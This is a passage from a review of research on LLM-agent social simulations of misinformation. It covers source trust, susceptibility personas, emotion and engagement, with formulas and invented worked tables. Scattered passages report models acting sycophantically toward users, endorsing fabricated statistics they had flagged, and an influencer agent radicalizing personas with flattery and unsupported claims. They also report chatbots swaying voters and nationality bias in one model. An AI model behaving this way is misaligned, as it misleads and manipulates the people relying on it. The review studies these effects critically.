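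In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and other subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added invented sources. Across 7,440 pairs, the models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 models also tended to favour social media accounts with more followers and newspapers with larger circulations. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

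Repetition could overturn this ranking. When the prompt contained two copies of a social media user's table and one conflicting table from a government agency, every model favoured the social media version, even though both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users as its sources, the models still favoured the government's table. The number of copies therefore mattered more than the number of users named as sources. In a simulator, a feed that shows both a post and a re-share of it could have the same effect, even if the researcher configured nothing to produce it.

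A model's self-reports about source trust, like those about its personality, don't reliably predict its choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was stronger than the one they showed when choosing between tables, and in 38 the two preferences were opposite.

A sender's nationality can also affect how much credit the sender receives. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, each under ten conditions that named different authors or none. Without a named author, average agreement was generally above 90%. When the prompt described the author as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, by 6.18 percentage points overall and 24.43 on international politics. That model rated its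 agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

The effect varied, and on the war in Gaza the same model agreed slightly more with Chinese authors. But adding nationalities to personas for realism may also change how much other agents trust them.

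### Credit from a sender's record

Agents can also judge senders by their track records. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a memory that records which agents were right on which kinds of task, so that a good record in one field doesn't automatically earn credit in another. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tests whether a model uses such a record. It shows the model five rounds of answers from two other agents, one always right and the other always wrong, and then has both agents answer a new question.

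Many people learn whether a source was right only much later, if at all, and may judge it by whether it agrees with them. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built trust this way by showing each language model a history in which other agents had agreed with its answers between 0% and 100% of the time, whether or not those answers were correct. Past agreement made a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters more likely to follow the agents on a new question, whether they were right or wrong. When they gave a plausible wrong answer, the model kept its own correct answer 67.5% of the time if they had never agreed with it before, and 54.0% if they always had. It accepted their corrections 67.1% of the time in the first case and 72.5% in the second.

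He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Governance*, base credit on whether other agents later come round to the same view. In their simulation, 100 generative agents divide resources between two scientific theories, one of which the researchers have designated as true. Each agent's credibility changes after every round:

new credibility = old credibility + η × (change in the theory's support signal) × e^(−κr)

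Here η sets the speed of learning, r is the share of resources that the agent's chosen theory receives, and κ sets how much extra credit early supporters receive. The support signal rises when a theory gains resources, especially if credible agents back it. An agent therefore earns the most credit by backing an unpopular theory just before it gains support.

Although 70 of the 100 agents initially supported the false theory, the group recovered faster under this rule than when every agent had an equal vote or when influence depended on wealth. But the rule includes no check on whether a theory is true, so a coordinated group could gain credibility by joining a false theory early and then bringing in more supporters. He and colleagues penalize sudden surges without credible backing, but acknowledge that manipulation can still defeat the method.

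### After a lie comes to light

Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when receivers sometimes catch a liar in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*. Their 50 agents gossip about one another's honesty, following numerical rules rather than using a language model. Each agent has a fixed honesty between 0 and 1, the share of its messages that state its real opinion. Agents give themselves away in 10% of their lies.

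Each receiver keeps a count of how many truths and lies it believes a sender has told:

reputation = (truths + 1) / (truths + lies + 2)

A stranger's reputation starts at 0.5. A sender with 18 apparent truths and no lies has a reputation of 19/20, or 0.95. If the receiver then catches a lie, the reputation falls only to 19/21, or about 0.90. When nothing reveals a lie, the receiver estimates the chance that the message was honest, partly from the sender's existing reputation. A good reputation therefore makes the sender's next lie more likely to pass as true.

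The researchers then made one agent lie in every message and gave it a strategy. It praised itself to groups of respected agents and privately flattered dishonest ones, who tended to praise it in return. In networks of small, connected groups, its reputation often exceeded 0.95, while an agent that always lied but lacked this strategy typically reached about 0.4. The strategy relied on constant attention, and when the other agents chose at random whom to gossip about, instead of returning to familiar names, the manipulator's reputation fell to about 0.1.

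Generative agents may keep trusting a sender even when they notice a deception. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials with six language models, which reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources. The models endorsed the source even when they had flagged the fabrication in their reasoning. Adding a note to an agent's memory that a sender has lied may therefore have little effect on what the agent believes.

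Such a note can still change whom the agent listens to. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain in Answer Accuracy* (2026), past experience affected which other agents a model consulted but did not detectably improve its answers. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents can see whether their neighbours' past actions matched their declarations. In experiments like these, researchers need to measure separately whether an agent avoids a known liar and whether it disbelieves one.

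### What a single credibility score leaves out

Suppose Victor lies in nine out of ten posts, and his followers believe nine out of ten, whether or not they are true. Nora tells the truth in nine out of ten posts, but her followers believe only one in ten, again whether or not they are true. On average, 81% of Victor's posts (0.9 × 0.9) are lies that his followers believe, and 81% of Nora's are truths that her followers reject.

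Suppose a simulator gives each agent a single credibility score, c, and uses it as both the chance that a post is true and the chance that followers believe it. Believed lies then make up (1 − c) × c of the agent's posts, which is never more than 25%, and disbelieved truths have the same limit. The simulator will therefore underestimate the harm that a popular liar like Victor can do.

Separate numbers for honesty and source trust still leave out competence. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) explains that research on how people judge sources distinguishes a speaker's knowledge from the speaker's motives. Both are easy to fake, and *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that people can freely make claims about a source. Victor can call himself a doctor in his profile, and the simulator may pass that claim to every agent who reads his posts.

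An honest agent can also spread falsehoods by mistake. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents in which none intended to deceive but some had read a misleading passage. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable restored up to 18 points when the agents voted on an answer. The same warning would not stop Victor, who already knows that his posts are false.

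## Susceptibility: how easily an agent is swayed

Two of Victor's followers may trust him equally and still react differently to the same post, because one changes her mind easily and the other hardly ever does. Researchers create such differences by describing an agent's demographic group, beliefs, outlook or personality, or by setting its level of open-mindedness directly. Each method is based on a different assumption about why some people are easier to sway than others.

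To find out how far a message moves a belief, a researcher must measure the belief before and after the message. Many misinformation researchers measure belief only once, and call people susceptible if they often accept false claims. Someone who has believed for years that 5G masts cause illness is susceptible in that sense, but another post about masts may not change this belief at all.

### Demographic descriptions

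Telling the model which group an agent belongs to takes only a few words, but it assumes that members of a group respond to false claims in similar ways and that the model learned an accurate picture of the group in training.

In *Persuasion at Play*, Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025) tested this method with the PANDORA framework. They gave three language models six personas: rural, urban, female, male, young (under 30) and old (over 60). The models read claims with human-written arguments for and against them, then judged whether each claim was true. On rumours from Twitter and Reddit, they judged between 45% and 60% of claims correctly, and urban, young and male personas did better than rural, old and female ones. In the EACL conference version, Borah, Mihalcea and Perez-Rosas (2026) report gaps of up to 15 percentage points between groups.

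Correctness is a poor measure of susceptibility because it depends on which claims the researchers choose. If half the claims are true, an agent that believes everything and an agent that believes nothing both score 50%. If all the claims are false, the agent that believes nothing scores 100%. One of PANDORA's datasets contained only false claims, and there the models scored much higher and the demographic groups did not differ significantly.

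PANDORA also put agents in pairs, drawn either from the same group or from opposite ones. The agents judged a claim separately, read arguments for and against it, discussed it for two rounds and judged it again. After reading human-written arguments, the pairs became less accurate, and in five of the six groups accuracy fell further when both agents came from the same group. Borah and colleagues compare this to an echo chamber. Female personas kept their accuracy better than male ones in pairs, although they had scored lower alone. A researcher who used "female" to make an agent more susceptible could therefore get opposite results in different experiments.

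The 2025 version compared the models with only four people per group, two of whom saw no persuasive text, so an apparent difference between rural and urban people could easily come from a few individuals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgements correlated with the human ones at 0.41, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other two models scored 0.12 and 0.03.

### Stated beliefs

A persona can also state what someone already believes, on the assumption that people accept claims that fit their existing views. *BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sorts survey questions into seven kinds of belief that psychologists have linked to misinformation. These include trust in science and the media, a tendency to suspect conspiracies, and moral values. It then adds each demographic group's most common answers in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, to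 the prompt.

Seven language models then predicted whether particular people had judged particular claims to be true. The human data came from a larger PANDORA dataset, in which 318 people judged three claims each, and from MIST, in which 409 people judged the same 100 claims. The researchers call the share of correct predictions alignment:

| Information in the prompt | Alignment on PANDORA | Alignment on MIST |
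|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 56.8% | 88.9% |
| Demographic group and the group's typical beliefs | 65.6% | 90.9% |

Predictions were worse with demographic labels alone than with no description. The lower row shows best cases, because the researchers report whichever kind of belief gave the highest accuracy. Adding all seven kinds of belief at once worked less well than adding one.

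Borah, Khan and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs may predict their judgements better than their demographics do. But the beliefs added to the prompts are a group's typical survey answers, chosen solely from the demographic label. Two rural participants who disagree about a claim get the same answers in their prompts, so the model will usually be wrong about one of them. The gain shows that a model uses a group's opinions better when the prompt states them than when the model has to infer them from the label. Adding individual information, in the form of two other judgements by the same participant, helped less than adding the group's typical answers.

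They also tested whether the models relied on stereotypes. They swapped one label for its opposite, such as "male" for "female", kept the claim the same, and counted how often the prediction changed. Both groups of people had judged some of these claims the same way, so for those claims the label should have made no difference. Mistral's predictions changed least often, while those of the Llama and DeepSeek models changed much more often.

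### Professions and mental schemas

A mental schema is a general way of interpreting events, such as a readiness to see conspiracies. Giving one to an agent assumes that the same outlook shapes a person's response to many topics. Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared schemas with professions in *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*. The five profession personas were a soldier, a college student, a retired person, an industrial worker and a financial analyst. The three schema personas were a conspiracy believer, someone susceptible to conspiracy theories, and a normal news reader. Each persona judged 2,132 headlines about subjects such as COVID-19, climate change and cancer, first with GPT-4 and then with a small Llama model.

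The personas' schemas affected their answers more than their professions did. With GPT-4, the conspiracy believer's agreement score was only 0.33 with the normal reader and 0.53 with the susceptible persona. Personas with different professions gave largely similar answers, although even the financial and industrial workers disagreed on some headlines.

This result depends heavily on the choice of labels. Unlike "financial analyst", "conspiracy believer" describes how someone reacts to dubious claims, which is what the experiment measures. The study also had no conspiracy-believing soldier or sceptical student, so it can't show whether a schema has the same effect in every profession.

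The conspiracy believer may also be a caricature. If 0.33 is the share of headlines on which the two agents agreed, they disagreed on two thirds of them, while an agent that flipped a coin would have disagreed on only half. Real believers in conspiracy theories probably accept a good deal of ordinary news. Most of the other personas were too accurate. Human annotators identified misinformation with about 63% accuracy, and six of the eight GPT-4 agents did better.

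### Personality

Describing an agent by its personality assumes that broad traits influence how people judge news. Pratelli and Petrocchi (2025) tested this against human data in *Evaluating the Simulation of Human Personality-Driven Susceptibility to Misinformation with LLMs*. They created one agent for each of 336 Americans in an earlier study and gave it that person's 30 answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The agents then rated the same 12 true and 12 false political headlines that the people had rated, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

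The researchers calculated each agent's news discernment:

discernment = average rating of true headlines − average rating of false headlines

An agent that gives true headlines an average of 3.2 and false ones an average of 1.9 has a discernment of 1.3. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with discernment in people and in two of the simulated populations:

| Trait | People | GPT-4o agents | GPT-3.5 Turbo agents |
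|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Negative emotionality (neuroticism) | −0.02 | −0.59 | 0.05 |
| Open-mindedness (openness) | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

Agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness correlated with discernment in the same direction in the GPT-4o agents as in people. But extraversion and negative emotionality correlated strongly with discernment in the agents, while neither had a significant correlation with it in people.

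Pratelli and Petrocchi compared the human and simulated correlations using cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions, regardless of their overall size. For the three traits that mattered in people, most GPT-4o populations scored between 0.87 and 0.94. The GPT-4o column in the table scores about 0.90 on those traits, even though its correlation for conscientiousness is nearly five times the human one. Conscientiousness accounts for about 1% of the variation in discernment among people and about 32% among the agents, based on the squared correlations.

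However, the agents did not necessarily react more strongly to the traits. In a regression that included all five traits, an extra point of agreeableness went with 0.09 more discernment in people and 0.11 more in the GPT-4o agents. For open-mindedness, the figures were 0.24 and 0.14. The agents' correlations are probably so high because little else distinguished the agents, whereas the people also differed in knowledge, politics and attention. A simulated population built this way would be too predictable, even if each trait had an effect of the right size. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* compares simulated respondents with people more widely, using three surveys.

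A single discernment score can hide an error, as the results for extraversion show. Extraverted people rated false headlines as more accurate than other people did but rated true ones about the same, so their discernment was lower. Extraverted GPT-4o agents gave higher ratings than other agents to both true and false headlines, so their discernment was about the same.

In *Personality Modeling for Persuasion of Misinformation using AI Agent*, Lou and Xu (2025) had agents try to change one another's minds. They used only six agents, one at each end of three Big Five traits: bold or shy, sympathetic or harsh, and nervous or calm. Every pair discussed six topics, including the false claims that HIV is an American biological weapon and that the MMR vaccine causes autism. That made 90 combinations of pair and topic, many of which were run dozens of times, according to the tables.

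The harsh agent persuaded the nervous one more often than the reverse on all six topics. On HIV, for example, it won 38 of 64 conversations and lost 14. The calm agent did better than the harsh one on every topic. However, the nervous agent did better than the calm one on five of the six. On the MMR vaccine, it persuaded the calm agent in 37 of 67 conversations and changed its own mind in 10. If this pattern is real, a single persuasiveness score for each agent could not reproduce it.

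The experiment is too small to establish that. Only one agent represented each end of a trait, so unusual wording in its prompt could explain its results. Lou and Xu also describe the harsh agent as analytical and critical, and attribute the bold agent's success to a non-aggressive style, but neither description follows from the assigned traits. Some results also conflict, such as the bold agent's success rate against the harsh one, which is 42.2% in the text and 33.2% in a figure caption. The results record which agent prevailed but not which one defended the false claim, so a high success rate could mean that an agent is good at spreading misinformation or good at correcting it.

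### Open-mindedness as a word and as a number

Describing an agent as "open-minded" to make it easier to sway may have the opposite effect. In the human data that Pratelli and Petrocchi used, open-minded people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. An agent that imitates them should be more willing to consider new ideas but also harder to fool.

Expressing susceptibility as a number avoids this ambiguity. Weisbuch and colleagues' open-minded agents had a wider threshold for listening to others, and the update weight in IO Factory scales how far a civilian's belief moves. But a single level of susceptibility for everything a person reads cannot represent someone who changes their mind readily about a new phone and never about abortion. The simulator would have to store a separate level for each topic, and researchers would need human data to set all of them.

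### The model's own susceptibility

A language model has a susceptibility of its own, regardless of the persona it is given. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that models trained on human feedback are often sycophantic, shifting towards a user's opinion whether or not it is correct. In networks, agents also tend to hold their position until enough neighbours disagree and then change it quite abruptly.

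Models are also biased towards some positions. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a test of nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, in which the agents' behaviour depended on both a tendency to follow the majority and a built-in leaning towards particular positions. If an agent with a gullible persona reads a post that denies climate change and still accepts climate science, the persona may have failed, or the model's leaning may have outweighed it. If the same agent comes to agree with a post that supports climate science, the persona may have had nothing to do with the change.

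The choice of model can matter more than how the agent is described. In the BELIEFSIM tests, alignment with people's judgements on MIST ranged from 59% with a DeepSeek model to 96% with a Qwen model, while adding beliefs and demographics improved the average by about two points. A researcher who compared gullible agents on one model with sceptical agents on another would mostly be comparing the models.

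Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues compared how strongly peers influence five language models and people, in a study published in *npj Complexity* on 6 November 2026. The Russian newspaper Век describes the study in *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026). The data on people came from two earlier experiments. In one, 277 participants assessed energy policies after learning how much support each had. In the other, 284 participants decided whether to switch to a messaging app after learning how many of their acquaintances used it. The language models answered similar questions, and overall they needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the participants did before making the same choice.

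The researchers then simulated how a choice would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. They ran 155,520 simulations with different shares of AI agents. The final number of adopters rose with the share of agents, and even a fairly small share could increase it. They do not report the size of the increase.

One agent's low threshold also affects what others do. Suppose Ana will adopt an app once four of her ten friends use it, and three already do. Another friend, Ben, will adopt it once four of his own friends have, but only two have. If an AI agent that needs only two examples takes Ben's place, it adopts the app at once and becomes the fourth user among Ana's friends. Ana then adopts it, which may lead some of her other friends to do the same.

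If the agents are meant to represent people, this bias could make a simulated cascade too large. In a network that includes AI agents, it would be a real feature. However, the experiments concerned policies and an app rather than false claims, and following others is often sensible. For example, a messaging app becomes more useful as more friends join, so switching for that reason is not a sign of gullibility. The researchers also calculated the spread from answers to structured questions rather than by running agents in a live social network.

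### Agents that become more extreme

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, studied susceptibility in AI agents themselves. They built 3,309 personas from the 2024 U.S. General Social Survey. Each persona combined one respondent's answers on topics such as age, religion, politics and trust in other people. A small Llama model played each persona in a 30-turn conversation with a second agent, the influencer, which tried to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme.

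The researchers use "resonance" for conversations in which the influencer targeted a belief that already mattered to the persona, and "persuasion" for those in which it targeted a belief the persona considered unimportant, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the persona answered questions about how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would commit, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. These answers did not become part of the conversation.

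To compare the two conditions, the researchers calculated:

Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

For example, suppose resonance raises the average importance of a belief by 0.8 more than its control does, and persuasion raises it by 0.5 more than its own control. Then Δ is 0.3, which means resonance had the stronger effect.

Both conditions made the agents' answers more extreme on all six measures, and resonance had the stronger effect on every one. All seven specific influence tactics tested also had some effect, but none was consistently the strongest. These tactics involved emotion, flattery, agreement, hostility to opponents or unsupported claims. Follow-up runs with a Qwen model gave similar results.

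The personas came from detailed survey records, but Seckin and colleagues report averages across all of them, so the results don't show whether distrustful, religious or politically extreme personas were easier to move. An agent's susceptibility also depended on the belief in question, so a single number for each agent cannot represent it.

Some of the measured change may be imitation. The influencer was told that it would devote extreme amounts of money and time to the belief, while the control was told that it would devote none. The persona then gave its own amounts in the questionnaire, so it could have picked up figures or enthusiasm from the conversation without becoming more convinced. Many of the important beliefs were also mild ones that few people would fight a war over. The published examples include the beliefs that retirement improves life and that time outdoors is good for health.

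Seckin and colleagues considered whether the agents were just drifting towards higher numbers or pleasing their partner. Related beliefs also became more extreme, while an unrelated one stayed comparatively stable. This is good evidence against a general drift, but it does not rule out pleasing, because an agent that imitates its partner's enthusiasm might extend it to related subjects too. The researchers state that "AI agents are not models of humans", and they present the results as a warning about agents that act for users or talk to one another.

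### Testing one trait at a time

Researchers can test whether a simulator's susceptibility trait works by changing only that trait and keeping the language model, the rest of the persona, the sender and the message the same. If the trait works, the agent's belief should move further at each higher level, and by an amount plausible for a person.

For Dana, the shop owner, the message could be the post about discarded ballots. The researcher creates three versions of Dana, with low, medium and high susceptibility, and each starts with a belief of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some runs show Dana the ballot post and others show an unrelated one, because a belief may drift even without a relevant message. These invented figures, each an average over many runs, would pass:

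| Dana's susceptibility | After an unrelated post | After the ballot post | Effect of the ballot post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 42 | 1 |
| Medium | 41 | 44 | 3 |
| High | 41 | 48 | 7 |

If the ballot post moved all three versions by 20 points, the trait would have no effect, and the movement would come from the model or something else the versions share. Han and colleagues' agreeable personas failed in much this way, since they conformed no more often. Effects of 1, 40 and 41 would be in the right order, but the trait would be closer to on-or-off than graded.

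Experiments with people give a rough idea of how far an agent's opinion might plausibly shift. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before a presidential election. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one that favoured Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. People may move further on subjects they have thought about less, but if a single post shifts the average agent by 30 points on a familiar political question, the result needs an explanation.

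An update formula can pass the test of order just because of how it is written, so the amount an agent's stance moves is the more informative part of the check. For example, raising the uptake setting in Yang and colleagues' formula moved an agent's final stance by the equivalent of 65 points out of 100.

The researcher should also repeat the test with a post saying that officials counted every ballot. An easily swayed Dana should move down after this post as readily as she moves up after the other. If she moves only towards the conspiracy, the trait has made her suspicious rather than susceptible. Farr and colleagues' conspiracy believer might well fail this test.

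A persona that passes the test with one language model may fail it with another. Kao and Volkova, in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, asked six models to adopt high and low levels of the same personality traits and found pronounced differences in how the models expressed those traits. Researchers therefore need to rerun the test whenever they change the model, even if the persona's wording stays the same.

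## Emotional state and engagement level: what makes an agent act

On a simulated platform, an agent's belief reaches other agents only when the agent posts, comments or re-shares. Dana, for example, may come to believe that officials threw ballots away but never share that belief. Two of the four traits, emotional state and engagement level, concern whether an agent shares what it believes. In simulations, only engagement level has a clearly measured effect on whether posts spread, although emotion is the more familiar explanation for why people share things.

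### Emotion in S³

*S³* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) is an early simulator in which every agent has an emotion, an attitude and a choice of actions. Its users, follower links and posts come from real online discussions of gender discrimination (8,563 users) and nuclear energy (17,945 users), and language models inferred each user's age, gender and occupation.

An agent's emotion is calm, moderate or intense, and every agent is calm until it hears of the event. When an agent receives a post, the program sends the language model the agent's demographics, its current emotion and the post, and the model determines whether the emotion changes. The prompt also includes a decay setting, because Gao and colleagues assume feelings fade with time. Attitude, which is positive or negative, changes in much the same way. The agent then forwards the post, writes a new one or does nothing.

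The simulator predicted a user's next emotion level correctly 71.8% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting whether a user would pass a message on, with accuracies of 66.2% and 69.5% on the two topics. These predictions scored 0.662 and 0.681 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Across the whole population, the spread of news simulated by S³ closely matched the real curve, but so did the spread predicted by older models that leave out emotion. On nuclear energy, the correlation with the real data was 0.967 for S³ and 0.971 for the independent cascade model, in which each person who shares has a fixed chance of passing the news to each neighbour. On gender discrimination, S³ did slightly better than the older models. A close match is therefore weak evidence that S³ simulates emotions correctly, or even that emotions affect how news spreads.

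Gao and colleagues include the agent's emotion in the prompt for writing new posts. The prompt for deciding whether to forward a post, as they describe it, contains only the agent's demographics and the post. An intensely angry agent is therefore no more likely to forward a given post than a calm one with the same demographics. Its anger can affect spread only indirectly, if it writes an angrier post and other agents respond to the wording.

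### Finer records of feeling

Three levels of intensity cannot distinguish delight from fury. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, instead stores two numbers between −1 and 1: valence, which is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how agitated the agent is. The language model reads a description of the agent's surroundings and proposes a target for each number. The program then moves the agent part of the way:

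new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × target

With λ = 0.5 and a target of 0.8, an agent's arousal rises from −0.2 to 0.3. If the target stays the same, the next update raises arousal to 0.55.

Durupinar simulated physical crowds rather than a social platform. Agents could see their neighbours' faces and gestures, hear their voices and feel the pressure of the crowd, but they could not see the numbers representing one another's emotions. No rule passed emotion directly between agents, yet alarm spread outward from the first frightened ones. How strongly personality affected an agent's reaction depended on the language model, and this influenced whether alarm spread. Changing the model may therefore start or stop emotional contagion even if the emotion code stays the same.

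*Sentipolis* (2026) links a similar continuous emotional state to each agent's memory, so that feelings carry over from one step to the next. In runs with 25 agents and 36 steps, this improved the agents' measured emotional intelligence but made them break social norms more often. That may be realistic, since people who are upset sometimes behave badly. But plausible emotions do not make an agent a good substitute for a person. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (2026), which generates emotional reactions to events for populations of personas, states that its results do not establish that the personas are psychologically equivalent to human subjects.

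### Reasoning through a social situation

In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far agents' reactions differ from people's and tried to reduce the difference. They use "introvert" to mean that language models miss subtle social cues. They simulated the participants in three Reddit discussions and compared the agents' stances, comment types and emotions with those of the real participants.

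They also gave 200 people and 200 agents a questionnaire about awkward situations, such as finding out that a close friend had left you out of a party. It asked how angry or rejected they would feel, whether they would want revenge, and whether they would forgive the other person. On several questions, people used the whole five-point scale while the agents' answers stayed within a narrow range. The agents' answers were also too consistent, with most correlations between them above 0.6 in size and the one between threatening the other person and trying to hurt them reaching 0.86. People's answers were much less correlated, so a person might be furious and still want to get along.

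Zhang and colleagues then had the agents work through five stages, based on a psychological theory of how people process social information. Before acting, an agent writes one short sentence for each:

1. whether it needs more information
2. how it understands the discussion
3. what it wants to achieve
4. which responses feel appropriate, given its mood and thoughts
5. whether the chosen response will move the conversation forward.

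The agent then posts, replies, retweets or does nothing. The researchers combined this with what they call emotion-guided memory. The long-term memory holds general social knowledge and a record of the agent's past behaviour, and the short-term memory holds the current interaction.

The first three rows below are F1 scores, which combine precision with completeness and have a maximum of 1. The last two rows are errors, so lower is better.

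| Comparison with the real discussions | Standard agents | With staged reasoning and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.626 | 0.745 |
| Type of content | 0.721 | 0.888 |
| Emotion | 0.613 | 0.697 |
| Error in the average attitude | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Error in the diversity of attitudes | 0.087 | 0.082 |

The agents matched people better on every measure, although the diversity of their attitudes hardly improved. It is unclear how much emotion contributed, because the researchers added the staged reasoning and the memory together and did not test the memory separately. They also don't explain how an agent's emotion determines what it recalls. The emotion score is ambiguous too, because the methods describe the third comparison as one of behaviour, such as posting and retweeting, rather than emotion.

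The prompts may also limit emotion, because they include instructions for every agent to be courteous, avoid quarrels and discuss matters rationally. These rules are sensible for a chatbot but odd for imitating Reddit users, since some of them go there to argue.

### An angry agent or an angry post?

Emotion can affect sharing in at least two ways. Dana may be angry before she opens the platform and re-share things she would normally ignore, or she may be calm and re-share a post because it is angrily worded. None of these studies separates the effect of an agent's emotional state on re-sharing from the effect of emotive wording in the post.

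Some designs cannot separate an agent's emotional state from the wording of its replies. In *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, Qiang (2025) has a language model write an agent's reply, runs a sentiment classifier on the reply, and records the result as the agent's emotion. An angry agent that writes politely would therefore count as calm.

Other designs change the messages or the feed rather than the agents' starting mood. In Seckin and colleagues' radicalization study, influencers used emotional tactics in the messages that the personas read. Münker and Rettinger's *twony* includes a feed that ranks posts by emotional intensity. If emotional posts spread further in that feed, it might be only because more agents see them. Münker and Rettinger present *twony* as a demonstration tool and have not validated its agents against people.

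Human data have the same gap. Vosoughi and colleagues found more surprise and disgust in replies to false rumours, but replies show only the emotions people expressed after reading the post. Qiang also reviews a large Facebook experiment from 2014, in which reducing the positive or negative content in people's feeds changed the emotional tone of their later posts. The result is evidence of emotional contagion, but it covers what people wrote, not what they re-shared.

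A simulator could separate the two effects with four conditions. The researcher would write the ballot claim once in neutral words and once in angry words, and show each version to a calm Dana and an angry Dana. Each condition needs many runs, and the program must hold Dana's emotion fixed until she has chosen an action, because otherwise the angry post would make the calm Dana angry too. These figures for how often she re-shares the post are invented:

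| | Neutral wording | Angry wording |
|---|---|---|
| Calm Dana | 4% | 7% |
| Angry Dana | 6% | 13% |

Here the angry wording alone adds 3 percentage points and Dana's anger alone adds 2. Together they add 9, so the remaining 4 come from the combination, perhaps because angry posts appeal most to people who are already angry. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a large effect of "emotion" but couldn't separate the effects of the wording, Dana's anger and their combination.

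### Setting engagement from outside the model

An agent, however angry, can re-share a post only when the simulator gives it a turn. In many simulators, ordinary code controls when agents act. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates a technology forum on the Reddit-like site Voat, also uses code to limit which actions agents can choose. At each turn, an agent can do nothing or choose one of two actions that the program has drawn at random. Reading has a weight of 40 in the draw, searching 10, commenting 6, sharing a link 6 and posting 0.5. If the program draws in proportion to these weights, posting is an option in only about 2.5% of turns.

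This keeps posting rare even if the language model would choose to post whenever it could, so we can learn little about the agents from how much they post. The weights for reading and searching are rough guesses, because the forum's data include what people wrote but not what they read.

Reward-based models make activity depend on what an agent expects to gain. Sittar, Guček and Grobelnik, in *Agent-Based Simulations of Online Political Discussions*, assume that people act when the expected reward is greater than that of not acting. Rewards include entertainment and reactions from others. The agents are "myopic", which means that they consider only the immediate reward. A logistic function converts rewards into the probability of logging in. In its simplest form, this is

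probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward for acting − reward for not acting))

An agent has a 50% probability of acting when the rewards for acting and not acting are equal, and about 73% when the reward for acting is higher by 1. Each agent also has a limited supply of time and energy, which activity uses up and rest restores, and a limit on how much it can use in one session. It forms its expectations from earlier sessions and gives more weight to recent ones.

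In runs with 51 agents and 30 steps, agents posted and commented much less when their budget and motivation were limited. Among runs that used real conversation history, runs without these limits averaged about 133 posts and 280 comments, compared with about 60 posts and 122 comments in runs with them. Many of the runs with limits also ranked the posts, so the limits may not explain the whole drop.

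Sittar and colleagues draw two further conclusions that their figures don't support well. They conclude that conversation history increases engagement, but most of the runs they contrast also differ in whether limits applied. Among the runs with limits, those without history had 77 and 80 posts, and those with history had between 50 and 71. They also suggest that agents with limited resources turn to likes and dislikes. But the counts for both actions are blank, not zero, in the runs without limits, so they can't be compared with the counts in the limited runs. The runs did not record re-sharing, so they cannot show how engagement affects cascades.

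### Seven participation styles

La Gatta, Orlando and colleagues (2026), in *From Who They Are to How They Act*, put engagement into the persona. They argue that an agent's occupation and interests establish who it is but leave open what it does on a platform. They therefore gave each agent one of seven participation styles, based on research into how people use online communities. The right-hand column shows what agents with each style did when Llama 3 70B ran them:

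| Style | What the prompt asks for | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Silent Observer | Watching without leaving a trace | Almost nothing |
| Occasional Sharer | Mostly silence, with re-shares of posts that clearly fit its interests | Often nothing, with some re-sharing |
| Occasional Engager | A few likes, dislikes or comments | Reacted in 76.1% of turns |
| Balanced Participant | A mixture of posts, re-shares and reactions | Posted in 51.8% of turns and re-shared in 46.6% |
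| Content Amplifier | Frequent re-sharing and reactions | Re-shared in 77.0% and reacted in 21.4% |
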